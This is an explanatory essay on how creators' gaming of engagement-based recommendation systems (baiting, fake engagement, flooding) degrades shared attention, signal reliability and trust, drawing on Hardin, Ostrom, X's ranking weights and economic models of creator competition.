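# The tragedy of the commons on online platforms: how gaming recommendation systems degrades shared information spaces

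## Commons, recommendation systems and engagement signals

A recommendation system is software that selects and orders the items each user of a platform sees. Facebook, YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and X all run one. Most of these systems rank items using records of what users do, such as clicking, liking, sharing, commenting and watching. These records are called engagement signals, and the systems treat them as evidence of what people want. A creator is any person, business, campaign or automated account that publishes on a platform and competes for recommendations. Creators can manipulate engagement signals to game the system, which means raising an item's rank without making it better for the people who see it.

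A shared information space is the body of posts, videos, pages and rankings that many people rely on to learn about the world. A creator who games the ranking keeps the extra reach, but everyone who uses the space shares the harm, which includes wasted time, less reliable rankings and a general loss of trust. Economists call it a tragedy of the commons when a shared resource is ruined in this way.

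### Hardin's pasture

The phrase comes from *The Tragedy of the Commons*, in which the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968) asked readers to picture a pasture open to all, where each herdsman keeps as many cattle as possible. A herdsman who adds an animal gets everything it earns but bears only a fraction of the loss from the extra grazing, because all the herdsmen share it. Each therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture fails. The English economist William Forster Lloyd had told much the same story in 1833. Hardin used it mainly to argue for limits on human population growth. Critics have attacked that conclusion ever since, but the reasoning about the pasture does not depend on it.

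Hardin wrote that an open pasture may work well enough for centuries because war, poaching and disease keep people and animals far below what the land can carry, a detail that summaries tend to omit. A resource that nobody manages can therefore look healthy until those checks disappear and the trouble starts.

A pasture is vulnerable when it is impractical to keep people out and one person's use leaves less for others. Economists classify goods by these two properties.

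| | Use leaves less for others | Use leaves as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to keep people out** | Private good: a sandwich | Club good: a subscription TV channel |
| **Hard to keep people out** | Common-pool resource: an ocean fishery | Public good: the light of a street lamp |

Hardin's pasture is a common-pool resource because it is open to all herders and grazing uses up the grass. An owner who fenced it would have a reason to limit the herd, and if grazing did not use up the grass, extra cattle would do no harm.

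The same arithmetic applies to a platform. Suppose 100 creators can each put a misleading headline on their posts. A creator who does so gains 3 units of benefit, but the headline also makes audiences slightly warier of everything they see, which takes 0.05 units from every creator, including the one who used it. If only one creator does this, that creator gains 2.95 units overall. If all 100 do it, each gains 3 units but loses 5 (100 × 0.05), and ends up with a net loss of 2.

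Foreseeing this outcome does not help any of the creators. A creator who stays honest while the other 99 cheat ends up at minus 4.95, but one who joins them ends up at minus 2. Whatever the others do, a creator is 2.95 units better off cheating than abstaining. Universal cheating is therefore an equilibrium, a state in which no participant can do better by changing only their own behaviour, although all 100 would prefer that nobody cheated. The 4.95 units of harm that each cheat does to the other 99 creators is an externality, a harm that falls on people other than the one who acts.

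Whether universal cheating hurts creators depends on how many of them there are. With the same figures but 50 creators, it would leave each of them half a unit better off than universal honesty would. It leaves them worse off only when there are more than 60. The example also makes misleading headlines look less harmful than they are. It holds the gain at 3 however many creators use them, although such headlines compete with one another for the same clicks, and it leaves out what readers lose.

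Not every commons ends in ruin. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, documented pastures, forests and irrigation systems that their users had governed well, some for centuries, under rules they made themselves. The danger lies in open access without rules, and Hardin later said that his title should have specified an *unregulated* commons.

### How an engagement-based ranking works

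Social media feeds began as subscriptions, in which users saw posts from the accounts they followed, usually newest first. Reshare buttons then let posts spread from person to person, and more recently platforms have moved towards feeds in which software picks items from anywhere on the platform. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan traces this shift in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) and argues that the major platforms' systems differ much less than people suppose. Almost all of them use engagement-based ranking, which orders items by how much engagement a model predicts they will produce.

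Platforms use engagement as a proxy for what they want. A platform may care about advertising income or whether users are still around next year, but it can't use either goal directly to choose which of two videos to show someone at this moment. Clicks and swipes give it feedback on every item within seconds. Companies also tune feeds to session length, engagement and return visits because these represent attention they can sell to advertisers, as another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute points out.

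The most detailed public example is X's "For You" feed. X (2026) described each stage of the feed in a code release in May. Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article for a Russian security news site, that the company added the working weights on 13 August.

When a user opens the app, the system first gathers candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows. The system finds the rest by representing the user's history and each post as lists of numbers and retrieving the posts whose numbers are closest to the user's. It then filters out duplicates, old posts, blocked authors and anything the user has already seen. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August code, puts the initial pool at a few thousand posts, of which 50 remain after scoring and 35 reach the feed.

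Next, a model estimates how likely the user is to take various actions on each candidate post, including liking, replying, copying the link and following the author, as well as muting, blocking and reporting. The estimate is based roughly on how similar users engaged with similar posts. Individual predictions are not very good. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, people engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. In aggregate, the systems are much better at finding what will appeal to a large audience or a particular niche.

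The system multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results:

**score(user, item) = Σ weight(action) × P(action | user, item)**

Σ is the sum over all actions, and P(action | user, item) is the predicted probability that this user takes that action on this item. Unwelcome actions have negative weights. After some adjustments, for instance to stop one author from filling the screen, the system sorts the candidates by score and shows the top ones.

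This example uses two invented posts, scored with four of the August weights that JOPR found. Post A explains how to patch a bicycle tyre. Post B says that cities should ban bicycles from main roads and asks who agrees.

| Action | Weight | A: probability | A: contribution | B: probability | B: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.06 | 0.300 |
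| Copy link | 20 | 0.005 | 0.100 | 0.004 | 0.080 |
| Report | −234 | 0.0001 | −0.023 | 0.0004 | −0.094 |
| **Score** | | | **0.177** | | **0.306** |

Post B scores much higher than post A, although the user is less than half as likely to like B and four times as likely to report it. B ranks first because a reply has more weight than a like. If the two had equal weight, A would score 0.132 and B 0.036.

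The formula multiplies each weight by the predicted probability of an action, not by a count of past actions, as JOPR explains. Reports are so rare that their probability needs a huge weight to have any effect on the score. A claim that spread after the August release, that one report cancels 468 likes, misread the weights by simply dividing 234 by 0.5.

Finally, the platform records what the user does with the feed. The latest actions shape the user's next set of candidates, and the platform trains the next version of the model on the accumulated records of all users. STRIPED's *Judicial Primer on Algorithmic Harms* (2026), a guide for courts from a Harvard public health programme, calls such systems "adaptive prediction loops". A distorted signal can therefore alter what the model learns about which posts people like, as well as briefly lifting a single post.

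### Scarce attention and Goodhart's law

Platforms rank posts because nobody can read everything. Instagram reported that in 2016, before it introduced its ranking algorithm, users missed 70% of the posts in their feeds, which came from accounts they had chosen to follow. Herbert Simon described the underlying problem in a 1971 essay quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015). He argued that information consumes the attention of the people who receive it, as rabbits consume lettuce, so that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention".

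Simon added that the burden of information falls mostly on its recipients. Someone who spends a minute writing a post that 100,000 people each look at for three seconds uses up about 83 hours of other people's time and bears none of that loss. By Simon's test, a device reduces the load on attention only if it takes in more information than it puts out. A recommendation system that sifts thousands of posts and shows 35 passes easily, provided that its scores track what is worth seeing.

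In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once authorities use them for control. Goodhart's law, as most people now state it, is that a measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target.

Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them when offered. Clicks are decent evidence of interest as long as nobody has a reason to manufacture them. Ranking by clicks gave creators a reason, because clicks brought reach, and misleading or sexualised thumbnails spread across the site. YouTube then switched to expected watch time, which gives less weight to videos that viewers abandon after a few seconds. But creators can also target a new measure. TikTok treats watching to the end as a strong signal. Short clips are easier to finish, and the Knight First Amendment Institute essay suggests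 that this may be why clips of under 15 seconds continued to dominate there after TikTok lifted its limit on length.

Platforms respond to gaming by adjusting their ranking formulas. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, written after Twitter published some of its code in 2023, observed that companies change their weights often and that publishing them may help people game the system. Twitter, now X, has kept changing its weights. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, X user Mick's AI-assisted reading of the later releases, reports that the penalty for a predicted "not interested" rose from 43.2 in August 2026 to 55.72 a few months later.

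### Baiting, faking and flooding

A clear title or a sharper photograph may raise a post's rank and also serve the people who see it, so not everything that does so is gaming. Gaming takes three forms, and one operator can use all three together.

Baiting gets real users to produce genuine engagement that is poor evidence of an item's worth. Examples include the misleading headline, "like if you agree" posts and the question at the end of the bicycle rant. Some advertisers use pictures of earwax or toenail fungus. So few people click on any advertisement that the ad system treats one click per thousand viewers as a success, even if that click came from morbid curiosity, and the click data does not record the disgust of the other 999. Bot detection does not help against bait, since every click comes from a person, so the platform has to judge the post itself. X has begun to do this with labels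 for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. A post with the reply label is supposed to get no credit for predicted replies, though Mick could not confirm from the public code that the final setting needed for this was turned on.

In fake engagement, bots, paid accounts or people who have agreed to like each other's posts supply the signals instead of interested users. Because X's formula uses predicted engagement, a bought like affects a post's score indirectly, by falsifying the record from which the model predicts, rather than by adding half a point. Raw counts may also matter in peripheral parts of the system. On Mick's reading, early likes help decide which new posts from smaller accounts are tried out on strangers, and a post's 1st and 32nd likes each open another route to people who do not follow its author. If that is right, a few dozen fake likes in the first hour could help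 a post far more than the same number a day later.

Flooding relies on volume and doesn't require trickery or false signals. Reach on these platforms is very uneven and hard to predict. A 2022 analysis cited in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay found that an account's most viewed TikTok video was on average 64 times as popular as its median one. If each post has a 1% chance of taking off, a creator who publishes 100 posts has a 63% chance of at least one hit, so it can make sense to publish many mediocre items instead of one good one. The effort of making each item used to limit this, much as disease and poaching limited the herds on Hardin's pasture. Generative AI removes most of that effort, and the result is AI slop, low-quality content that creators mass-produce with AI, usually to collect views or payments.

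X's defences against high-volume posting mostly apply to each author separately. When several posts by one author compete for places in the same feed, the second keeps 62.5% of its score and the third about 44%, down to a floor of 25%. This limits a prolific individual, but if an operator spreads the same number of posts over 50 accounts, each account's first post keeps its full score. X has also written a rule that would show only the highest-scoring copy when several accounts post the same image, but it was switched off when Mick reviewed the code.

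## What is shared on a platform, and whether it is a commons

Hardin's reasoning applies to a platform only if something on it is a common-pool resource, like the grass in his shared pasture. The audience's attention, the reliability of engagement signals, and users' trust in what they find are better candidates than posts, which any number of people can read without using them up.

### Overuse and pollution

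Adar and Huberman (2000) found that about 70% of users of Gnutella, a file-sharing network, shared no files, while 1% of the hosts that did share supplied about half of the answers to requests. They called this a tragedy of the commons. The philosophers Greco and Floridi disagreed in *The tragedy of the digital commons* (2004), because downloading a song copies it and removes nothing. In their view, a user who contributes nothing merely misses an opportunity to improve the network.

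Greco and Floridi argued that a real digital tragedy can come about in two ways. Users may take too much of a finite resource, such as bandwidth, or add something that spoils it for everybody. Hardin's essay covered both, since the herdsman's reasoning also applies to someone who dumps waste on common land. Greco and Floridi's example of pollution was spam, which apparently made up more than 45% of email traffic at the time. They added that programs can cause damage too. A worm, which copies itself from one computer to the next, uses up bandwidth and fills the network with redundant data.

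The distinction matters for recommendation systems because creators overuse attention, whereas they pollute signals and trust.

### Attention

The writer Matthew Crawford introduced the phrase "attentional commons" in a 2015 New York Times article, *The Cost of Paying Attention*. A supermarket card reader had shown him advertisements while he waited to enter his PIN. At an airport, pictures of lipsticks covered the security trays, making it easy to overlook a memory stick of the same size. Crawford suggested treating attention like air and water, as a resource that some people will make unusable for others unless rules stop them. He most wanted to protect silence, meaning the condition of not being addressed.

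His cases differ from Hardin's pasture, though, because someone in charge of those trays let one company advertise on them, and others couldn't do so without permission. Crawford himself complains that we have "auctioned off" public space, and a space that its custodians sell is more like an enclosed field than an open one.

*A Knowledge Producer's View on the Knowledge Commons* (Noual, 2023) argues more exactly that knowledge is not used up when people absorb it, but their attention is. Someone straining to understand category theory, a branch of mathematics, cannot attend to anything else at that moment, so knowledge producers compete for attention even when they have no quarrel with each other. Attention also renews itself but cannot be stored, so an hour of it left unused today does not add to what is available tomorrow.

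Attention is therefore more like road space than a fishery. Overfishing can destroy the stock that would have produced next year's catch, but a crowded feed, like a traffic jam that clears by evening, wastes today's attention and leaves tomorrow's supply much as it was. Noual doubts that the tragedy is unavoidable and proposes a shared format for linking related pieces of knowledge, partly to help readers navigate a more condensed record.

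Anderson and de Palma (2008), in *Information Congestion*, worked out the economics for junk mail, spam and telemarketing. Each sender in their model pays a cost to send one message and profits only if the recipient examines it. The recipient examines a limited number, *m*, and picks them at random because nobody can tell what is in a message before opening it. If *n* messages arrive, each has a chance of *m/n*. More senders join until the last one only just breaks even:

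**(m / n) × profit of the last sender if examined = cost of sending**

Each new message lowers the chance of all the others, and its sender has no reason to care.

Suppose 1,000 firms can write to a household that opens 100 letters, and the value of an opened letter to its sender falls in even steps from $10 for the best-placed firm to nothing for the worst. If a letter costs one cent to send, 990 firms write, and the 100 opened letters earn them about $505 in total. If a fee raises the cost to a dollar, only the top 500 firms write, and the 100 opened letters earn $750. The household still opens 100 letters, but the firms and whoever collects the fee are together about $250 better off.

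A recommendation system is supposed to spare users this lottery. If it always found the best 35 posts, the number of poor ones creators uploaded would hardly matter. Gaming makes the ranking less informative, so the feed becomes closer to a random selection of posts.

It is harder to say whether anyone can keep creators away from an audience. In *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time*, Belgroun, Michel and Gandon (2025) distinguish the individual attention of a person reading a book from the joint attention of friends at a football match and the collective attention of an audience that knows it is watching the same popular video. People can in principle withhold their individual attention, but a notification, like someone shouting nearby, is hard to ignore. They argue that collective attention is non-excludable on a platform where users publish freely, unless the platform has built in a way to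 exclude creators, such as banning or downranking.

Every ranking pushes some posts down, so every platform with a recommendation system already has a way to exclude posts from users' attention. Exclusion is still hard to do well, because the platform has to recognise gaming before it can act, and an operator who loses one account can open another.

### The reliability of engagement signals

People can consult a like count without making it less reliable. A thousand honest creators can depend on the same ranking, and it works equally well for all of them. As long as everyone is honest, reliability is more like street lighting than pasture, because one person's use leaves no less for others. False or careless signals reduce reliability, so Hardin's account of pollution fits better than his account of grazing.

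It is hard for platforms to exclude people here because they want strangers to react to content. A ranking that counted only likes from users the platform had vetted would be harder to fake, but it would reflect much less of what everyone else enjoys.

Signals can lose their value even if nobody cheats. *Reputation inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) describes how this happens to the public ratings that trading partners give each other in online marketplaces. Raters don't want to harm a seller, so they feel pressure to leave an above-average score, and that raises the average. A score that once looked respectable then looks poor, so an honest rating harms the seller more than it used to. An earlier version of the study, *Reputation in the Long-Run*, examined a marketplace where scores had risen sharply and attributed at least 35% to 45% of the rise to lower standards rather than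 to happier customers.

The marketplace then introduced a new feedback system. Raters were candid while their answers were private, but the new scores also inflated once they became public. A degraded signal evidently does not recover by itself while the pressure that degraded it continues. A platform can replace the signal, as YouTube replaced clicks with watch time, but the replacement then starts to degrade too.

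Deliberate manipulation adds to the problem. In the theoretical model of *Harvesting Ratings*, buyers rate value for money, and later customers cannot tell whether a good rating reflects quality or a low price. Low-quality sellers can therefore enter a market with low prices, collect good ratings and profit from them later. Ratings become less informative, and some good newcomers, who have the most trouble establishing a reputation, stay out. Making it easier to rate produces more ratings, but each is less informative. Buyers in a marketplace have at least paid for what they are rating, whereas liking a post takes almost no effort, so there is little reason to expect likes to resist manipulation better.

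### Trust

*Section 230 and a Tragedy of the Commons*, a 2021 column by the management scholar Michael Cusumano in *Communications of the ACM*, identifies the common resource as user trust in a relatively open internet. Cusumano compares losing that trust to felling the last tree on Easter Island. In his version, the herdsmen are the platforms rather than the creators. Fake news and conspiracy theories have been better for business than real news, so each platform gains by letting them spread, but together the platforms risk reaching a point where very few people believe what they read online. He points to years of declining trust in Facebook, Twitter and Amazon's product reviews, but does not estimate how much of the decline the platforms caused.

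Honest use does not deplete trust either. A reader who believes an accurate article, and later finds out that it was accurate, probably trusts the next one more. A deceptive creator uses up trust that honest creators built, but only if readers cannot tell them apart. If readers can, the deception damages only the deceptive creator's own reputation. Trust is therefore a commons to the extent that users judge posts by where they found them rather than by who made them.

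In Anderson and de Palma's model, recipients can judge messages only by their average quality, so they open them until the effort of opening one more equals the benefit they expect from an average message. If the extra messages that cheap sending attracts are also worse for recipients, the average falls and people open fewer messages, including good ones. Anderson and de Palma give a figure of 46% for the share of bulk mail in the United States that went to landfill or recycling unopened. In the model, attention returns as soon as the average improves, because recipients correctly foresee what they will receive. Real users have to notice the improvement first, which may take a long time if they have stopped looking.

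A low average is a fault of the place. Amico-Korby, Harrell and Danks (2024) argue in *Environmental epistemology* that places can be judged in this way, and they compare a platform to a house without a working bathroom. The house is bad for anyone who might live there, even if lightning destroyed the bathroom and the architect did nothing wrong. Similarly, someone can criticise Facebook as a place where misinformation spreads easily without calling any particular user irrational. This helps explain why the damage from gaming is greater than the total harm to the individuals fooled. It does not make the platform a commons, however, because a house can be judged in the same way and still have an owner.

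### Platforms have owners

On one view, a degraded Facebook feed is badly managed private property, not a commons. Hardin's pasture was overgrazed because nobody could restrict access to it, whereas Meta can remove any Facebook account, change how it ranks posts, and keep the profits from doing either well.

Anderson and de Palma's own comparison of mailboxes with television supports the objection. A mailbox is open to any sender, but a television channel belongs to a company that limits advertising because too much of it drives viewers away. They also found that a single profit-seeking gatekeeper did better than a system in which each recipient sets a personal price for being contacted, as long as messages were only a moderate nuisance.

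The trouble is that people use more than one platform. Anderson and Peitz (2020), in *Ad Clutter, Time Use, and Media Diversity*, modelled viewers who divide their time among several media companies and can absorb only a fixed number of advertisements, *m*. A monopolist would never show more than *m*. If it showed a larger number, *a*, each advertisement would have a chance *m/a* of sticking, so the platform could charge only that fraction of *p(a)*, the price that its least eager advertiser would pay for certain attention. Its revenue would be:

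**a × (m / a) × p(a) = m × p(a)**

The number of advertisements cancels out, and *p(a)* falls as the platform admits advertisers willing to pay less. Every advertisement beyond *m* therefore loses the monopolist money.

This restraint weakens when there are several platforms, because an extra advertisement on one makes viewers less likely to absorb those on the others. A platform that supplies a tenth of the advertisements people see bears only about a tenth of that loss. In the model, small platforms therefore carry more advertising than large ones, and advertising increases on every platform when a new one enters. Viewers gain variety, but they can still end up worse off if the new platform is unattractive enough. As casual evidence, Anderson and Peitz cite Nielsen figures in which American broadcast networks, which have larger audiences, showed fewer minutes of commercials than cable networks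 did.

The model concerns advertisements, but a platform deciding how much clickbait to allow is in a similar position if some of the time its users waste is time they would have spent on other sites. Loss of trust probably spreads across sites in the same way. Someone who has fallen for fake reviews on one site may become warier of reviews everywhere, and the site that allowed the fake reviews bears only part of the harm. Cusumano's argument depends on this spillover, though he does not measure it.

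The objection is strongest against engagement signals. X owns its record of likes, other platforms do not use it to rank posts, and false entries make X's own feed worse. If fake likes persist, it is probably because they are hard to detect or because X benefits from inflated numbers, not because the record has no owner.

### Owners choose what to reward

Another criticism accepts that platforms do harm but attributes it to the relationship between the owner and its users. Creators respond to whatever the ranking rewards, and the owner chose the ranking. According to Belgroun and colleagues, advertising brings in more than 95% of Meta's revenue, and a company that sells attention has a clear reason to collect as much as it can. If people regret their feeds, the ranking may still be working as the owner intended.

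Cusumano also considers this diagnosis, calling it moral hazard, in which people take more risks when others bear the consequences. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields platforms from civil liability for what their users post, so a platform can profit from a falsehood at little risk to itself. Newman (2026) argues more broadly in the Stanford Law Review that American law already structures attention markets deeply, and in ways that reward extraction. If he is right, the open pasture is a misleading picture, because lawmakers built much of the present arrangement and could replace it.

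Yet a change of objective would not be enough. An owner with no interest in advertising, who wanted only to show people what they would be glad to have seen, would still need some observable sign of it. Goodhart's law would apply to that sign as it did to clicks. Competition among creators also matters. If a platform that rewards outrage had only one creator, that creator would bear all the harm that outrage does to the creators' side of the platform, and so would have more reason to hold back than any one of a hundred would. The owner's objective largely determines which kind of bad content the platform rewards, while competition explains why creators keep producing it even when they would all prefer to stop.

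People who blame the owner's incentives look to liability and revenue for a remedy. Cusumano wants Congress to narrow Section 230 so that the public can hold platforms accountable at least for advertisements and profits tied to deliberately spreading dangerous falsehoods, and he urges companies to police themselves more aggressively before that happens. Such changes would make owners care more about gaming but would not make it easier to detect.

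### Users can leave

Attention may not be a shared resource. It belongs to individuals, who can close an app, and a platform that wastes their time should lose them to a better one.

Belgroun and colleagues cite French figures from 2024 in which between a quarter and a third of users considered their screen time excessive and half had trouble reducing or stopping their digital activities. These figures cover digital life in general rather than any one platform, and they don't show that users were unable to stop. But a user who leaves a social network also leaves behind the people on it, who are often the reason for using it, and one person's departure does little to persuade them to leave too.

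Leaving can also make matters worse for those who stay. Anderson and de Palma note that viewers who buy devices to skip television advertisements tend to be those who dislike advertisements most, and broadcasters then show more of them to the tolerant viewers who remain. Crawford saw something similar at Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris, where the business-class lounge was almost silent and had no advertisements on its walls. The people who could pay to avoid the public hall included the sort of people who decide what it is like.

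If attention is nevertheless a personal possession, the natural remedy is a personal right. Crawford proposed a right not to be addressed, which would apply to those who treat his mind as a resource to be harvested but not to people who speak to him face to face. *Quiet Enjoyment* (2025), an article in the Stanford Technology Law Review, argues that a modern right to attention could build on one that developed in the early twentieth century. Newman, in work cited by Belgroun and colleagues, warned in 2019 that attention rights would conflict intractably with advertisers' speech rights.

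America's Do Not Call list, which lets people refuse telemarketing calls, gives some idea of how an individual right works. In Anderson and de Palma's model, such a list is better than a total ban, but too many people sign up because they ignore the profits that callers lose. Telemarketers' lost profits may not trouble some readers, but the problem is more serious on a platform, where honest creators also lose anyone who gives up on a polluted feed.

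### Where the comparison is strict and where it is loose

Attention is the closest match to a common-pool resource. When one creator takes a minute of a person's attention, no other creator can have that minute, and although each platform controls access to its own feed, no one controls access to the person's whole day. The comparison is loose in only one respect, which is that overcrowding wastes attention without destroying it, because attention renews itself. The comparison points to caps or charges on the attention that creators and platforms take. Limiting one platform does little if its rivals absorb the time this frees, which is a reason to consider measures that cover all large platforms, such as the tax on attention capture that Belgroun and colleagues propose.

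The comparison to a commons is looser for engagement signals. Creators, like the herdsman, can gain individually by damaging something others rely on, but honest use does no damage, and the harm from false signals falls largely on a record that one company owns and can repair. That company is therefore mainly responsible for making false signals harder to produce, detecting more of them, and retiring measures that no longer track quality. The case for outside intervention is stronger where the company profits from inflated figures.

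People also damage trust by polluting it rather than overusing it, but no owner can repair it, and it may return slowly. When one platform cleans up its feed, competitors that do not clean up theirs also benefit. This suggests a need for rules that bind platforms jointly, whether governments impose them or the participants devise them, as the villagers in Ostrom's studies did. The alternative is to help users tell reliable creators from unreliable ones, so that creators who deceive users damage their own reputations rather than those of all creators.

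## Why creators game the ranking: models of competition for recommendations

Whether a creator benefits from gaming the ranking depends on what rival creators do and how much gaming users will tolerate. The example of 100 creators with misleading headlines left out both. Computer scientists and economists have built models that account for the competition. In these models, creators choose what to publish, the platform ranks it, and the top-ranked creator gets the user's attention.

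### Quality and gaming in the same post

In *Clickbait vs. Quality*, Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) modelled creators who each publish one post and choose how much quality and how much gaming to put into it. Users like quality and dislike gaming, but both produce engagement. On Twitter, for example, careful fact-checking might persuade people to share a post, and an offensive phrase might provoke them to share it with an angry comment. If the ranking counts both kinds of share equally, creators can get shares with less effort by using the offensive phrase.

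The simplest version of the model has three formulas:

**platform's score = q + g**

**creator's cost = q + γg**

**user's benefit = q − g/t + α**

Here γ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the cost of a unit of gaming when a unit of quality costs 1. The user's tolerance of gaming is *t*, and α is the user's benefit from a post made with no effort on either quality or gaming. A user whose benefit would be negative leaves. The platform can predict this, so it shows the highest-scoring post that the user will accept. That post's creator earns 1, and the other creators earn nothing but still bear the cost of making their posts.

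Suppose that *t* = 1, α = 1 and γ = 0.1.

| Post | q | g | Score | Creator's cost | User's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Gaming only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Twice as much gaming | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | −1 (user leaves) |
| Cheapest acceptable post that scores 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.65 | 0 |

Gaming gets a creator to a score of 1 with a tenth of the effort that quality would take, but that much gaming cancels out everything the user would have enjoyed. To score higher, the creator has to add a unit of quality for each extra unit of gaming, or the user leaves. The user ends up no better off, because the creator adds only enough quality to keep them from leaving.

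Higher-quality posts therefore also contain more gaming, and the posts with the highest scores contain the most of both. Immorlica and colleagues proved this for users who all have the same tolerance for gaming. When users' tolerances differ, the pattern is certain only among posts aimed at the same type of user.

Being shown is worth 1, so no creator will spend more than 1 on a post. In the example, this limits the score to about 2.64, with 0.82 units of quality and 1.82 of gaming. In equilibrium, creators vary their posts unpredictably between no effort and the maximum. If they all published the maximum post, all but one would lose money, and if they all settled on a cheaper one, a rival could beat it with slightly more effort.

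### What the competition does to users

Immorlica and colleagues compared ranking by engagement with ranking by quality alone, which a real platform can't observe directly, and with choosing at random among the posts a user would accept. With the same numbers and two creators, their equilibrium formulas give these averages:

| Platform's rule | Quality of the post shown | Engagement | User's benefit | Profit per creator |
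|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by engagement | 0.52 | 2.03 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Rank by quality | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| Choose at random | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Users do far worse under engagement ranking than under random choice. When the platform picks posts at random, creators have no reason to put effort into them, so they publish effortless posts, which are still worth 1 to the user. Under engagement ranking, creators compete until that value falls almost to 0. The two creators also do worse, because their combined effort is, on average, as great as the value of being recommended.

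This result holds whenever users are alike and get some value from effortless posts. If they get none, they end up with zero under both rules. If users differ in tolerance, either rule can be better. In a version of the model about watch time, Immorlica and colleagues found cases with two types of user in which engagement ranking was better, but these cases required the two tolerances to be fairly close.

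Differences in tolerance can also make engagement ranking produce less engagement than quality ranking. A post with enough gaming to win over tolerant users drives away the others, so each creator must target one type of user. With many types, a creator can hope to win only a small share of the audience and has little reason to invest in quality. If most users also have low tolerance, creators cannot make up for the missing quality with more gaming. Under quality ranking, creators compete for the whole audience because quality appeals to everyone. When users are all alike, engagement ranking produces at least as much engagement as quality ranking, as in the table.

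The most surprising result is that making gaming more expensive can lower the quality of what users see. Creators compete with a limited budget, and they game first because it is cheaper. The more their gaming costs, the less they have left for quality. The same formulas show how this works with two creators:

| Cost of gaming, γ | Quality of the post shown | User's benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
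| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.27 |
| Above 1 | 0.67 | 1.67 |

Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms should publish their ranking formulas, because creators would then waste less effort working out how to game them. The last column weakens this advice. As gaming gets harder, quality falls but users are slightly better off, because more posts contain too little gaming to cancel out all their benefit. The theorem does not cover the bottom row, where gaming takes more effort than improving quality. Creators there have no reason to game and compete on quality alone. In this example, then, users gain little unless gaming becomes harder than improving quality.

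### The test on Twitter data

Immorlica and colleagues looked for the link between quality and gaming in survey data that other researchers had collected for an audit of Twitter's feed. The 1,730 participants had answered questions about the top ten tweets in their personalised feed and in a chronological one. Immorlica and colleagues measured gaming by the participants' ratings of how angry each tweet's author seemed, from 0 to 4, and quality by the number of favourites (likes). They then calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and are positive when angrier tweets tend to have more favourites.

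| Feed | All tweets | Political | Non-political |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 0.131 | 0.092 | 0.048 |
| Chronological | 0.086 | 0.138 | 0.004 |

The correlations are all positive but weak, and all but the smallest are statistically distinguishable from zero. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that they may be weak because participants used the anger scale differently. In the personalised feed, the correlation is higher for all tweets together than for political or non-political tweets separately, so part of it probably comes from political tweets being both angrier and more popular than the rest.

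Favourites are also a poor measure of quality because they are an engagement signal. If anger makes people more likely to favourite a tweet, angry tweets will have more favourites even when they are no better than calm ones. That would show that gaming works, which is an assumption of the model, but it would not test the model's prediction that gaming and quality go together. A proper test would need a measure of quality that anger cannot inflate, such as fact-checkers' ratings.

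### Adding trust that can run down

Gaming in this model does not ruin a shared resource, because *t* and α stay the same however much creators game. A user who has just seen a heavily gamed post is no warier of the next one. Gaming still hurts creators, who have to match one another's gaming, and users, who find it annoying. For the model to describe a commons, α would have to fall as gaming accumulated, so that one creator's gaming made users less willing to accept everyone's posts.

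In *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024) reviewed mathematical models of recommendation systems and found that researchers had mostly studied viewers' behaviour separately from creators'. Their introductory example illustrates this gap. In it, a viewer's attention span halves at each step and then grows by the quality of the video just watched. Watch time is quality multiplied by attention span.

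If quality stays at 0.5, attention span settles at 1 and watch time at 0.5. If quality drops to 0.4, watch time falls immediately to 0.4, then gradually to 0.32 as attention span shrinks to 0.8. A 20% cut in quality eventually reduces watch time by 36%. In the example, one platform supplies every video. If 100 creators supplied them instead, a creator who lowered quality would bear only about a hundredth of the later decline.

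*Modeling Misinformation as a Commons Problem* (2026) includes a shared stock of trust. Attention to credible content repairs it, and attention to misinformation depletes it. As trust falls, credible content takes more effort to evaluate, so people turn to misinformation, which reduces trust further. Whether trust stays high or spirals downwards depends on whether the repair or the harm is greater. The model covers how readers divide their attention, but not how much creators choose to game the ranking.

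*An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity* (2026) models how creators and audiences adapt. Creators choose whether to make good content, and audiences choose whether to make the effort to be selective. In one outcome, most content is poor and most people have stopped being selective. The starting point matters less than whether creators gain from making good content and whether audiences can recognise it. Because poor content makes good content harder to find, it is better to help audiences tell the difference before quality has collapsed.

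In *Matching of Users and Creators in Two-Sided Markets with Departures* (2024), users leave a platform when recommendations are too far from their interests, and creators leave when too few people watch them. Departures can therefore lead to more departures, because creators lose viewers when users leave. But users in this model leave because of poor matches, not gaming.

Trust may also take a long time to build. *After One-Click Video* (2026) describes a reader who judges a recommender by experience. If the reader starts out neutral and is satisfied with *h* of the first *m* recommendations, the expected chance that the next one is good is:

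**(1 + h) / (2 + m)**

After 18 good recommendations out of 20, trust in the recommender is (18 + 1)/(20 + 2), or 86%. No single recommendation changes this figure much, so a platform cannot gain trust quickly. But this is trust in one recommender, so it is not a shared resource.

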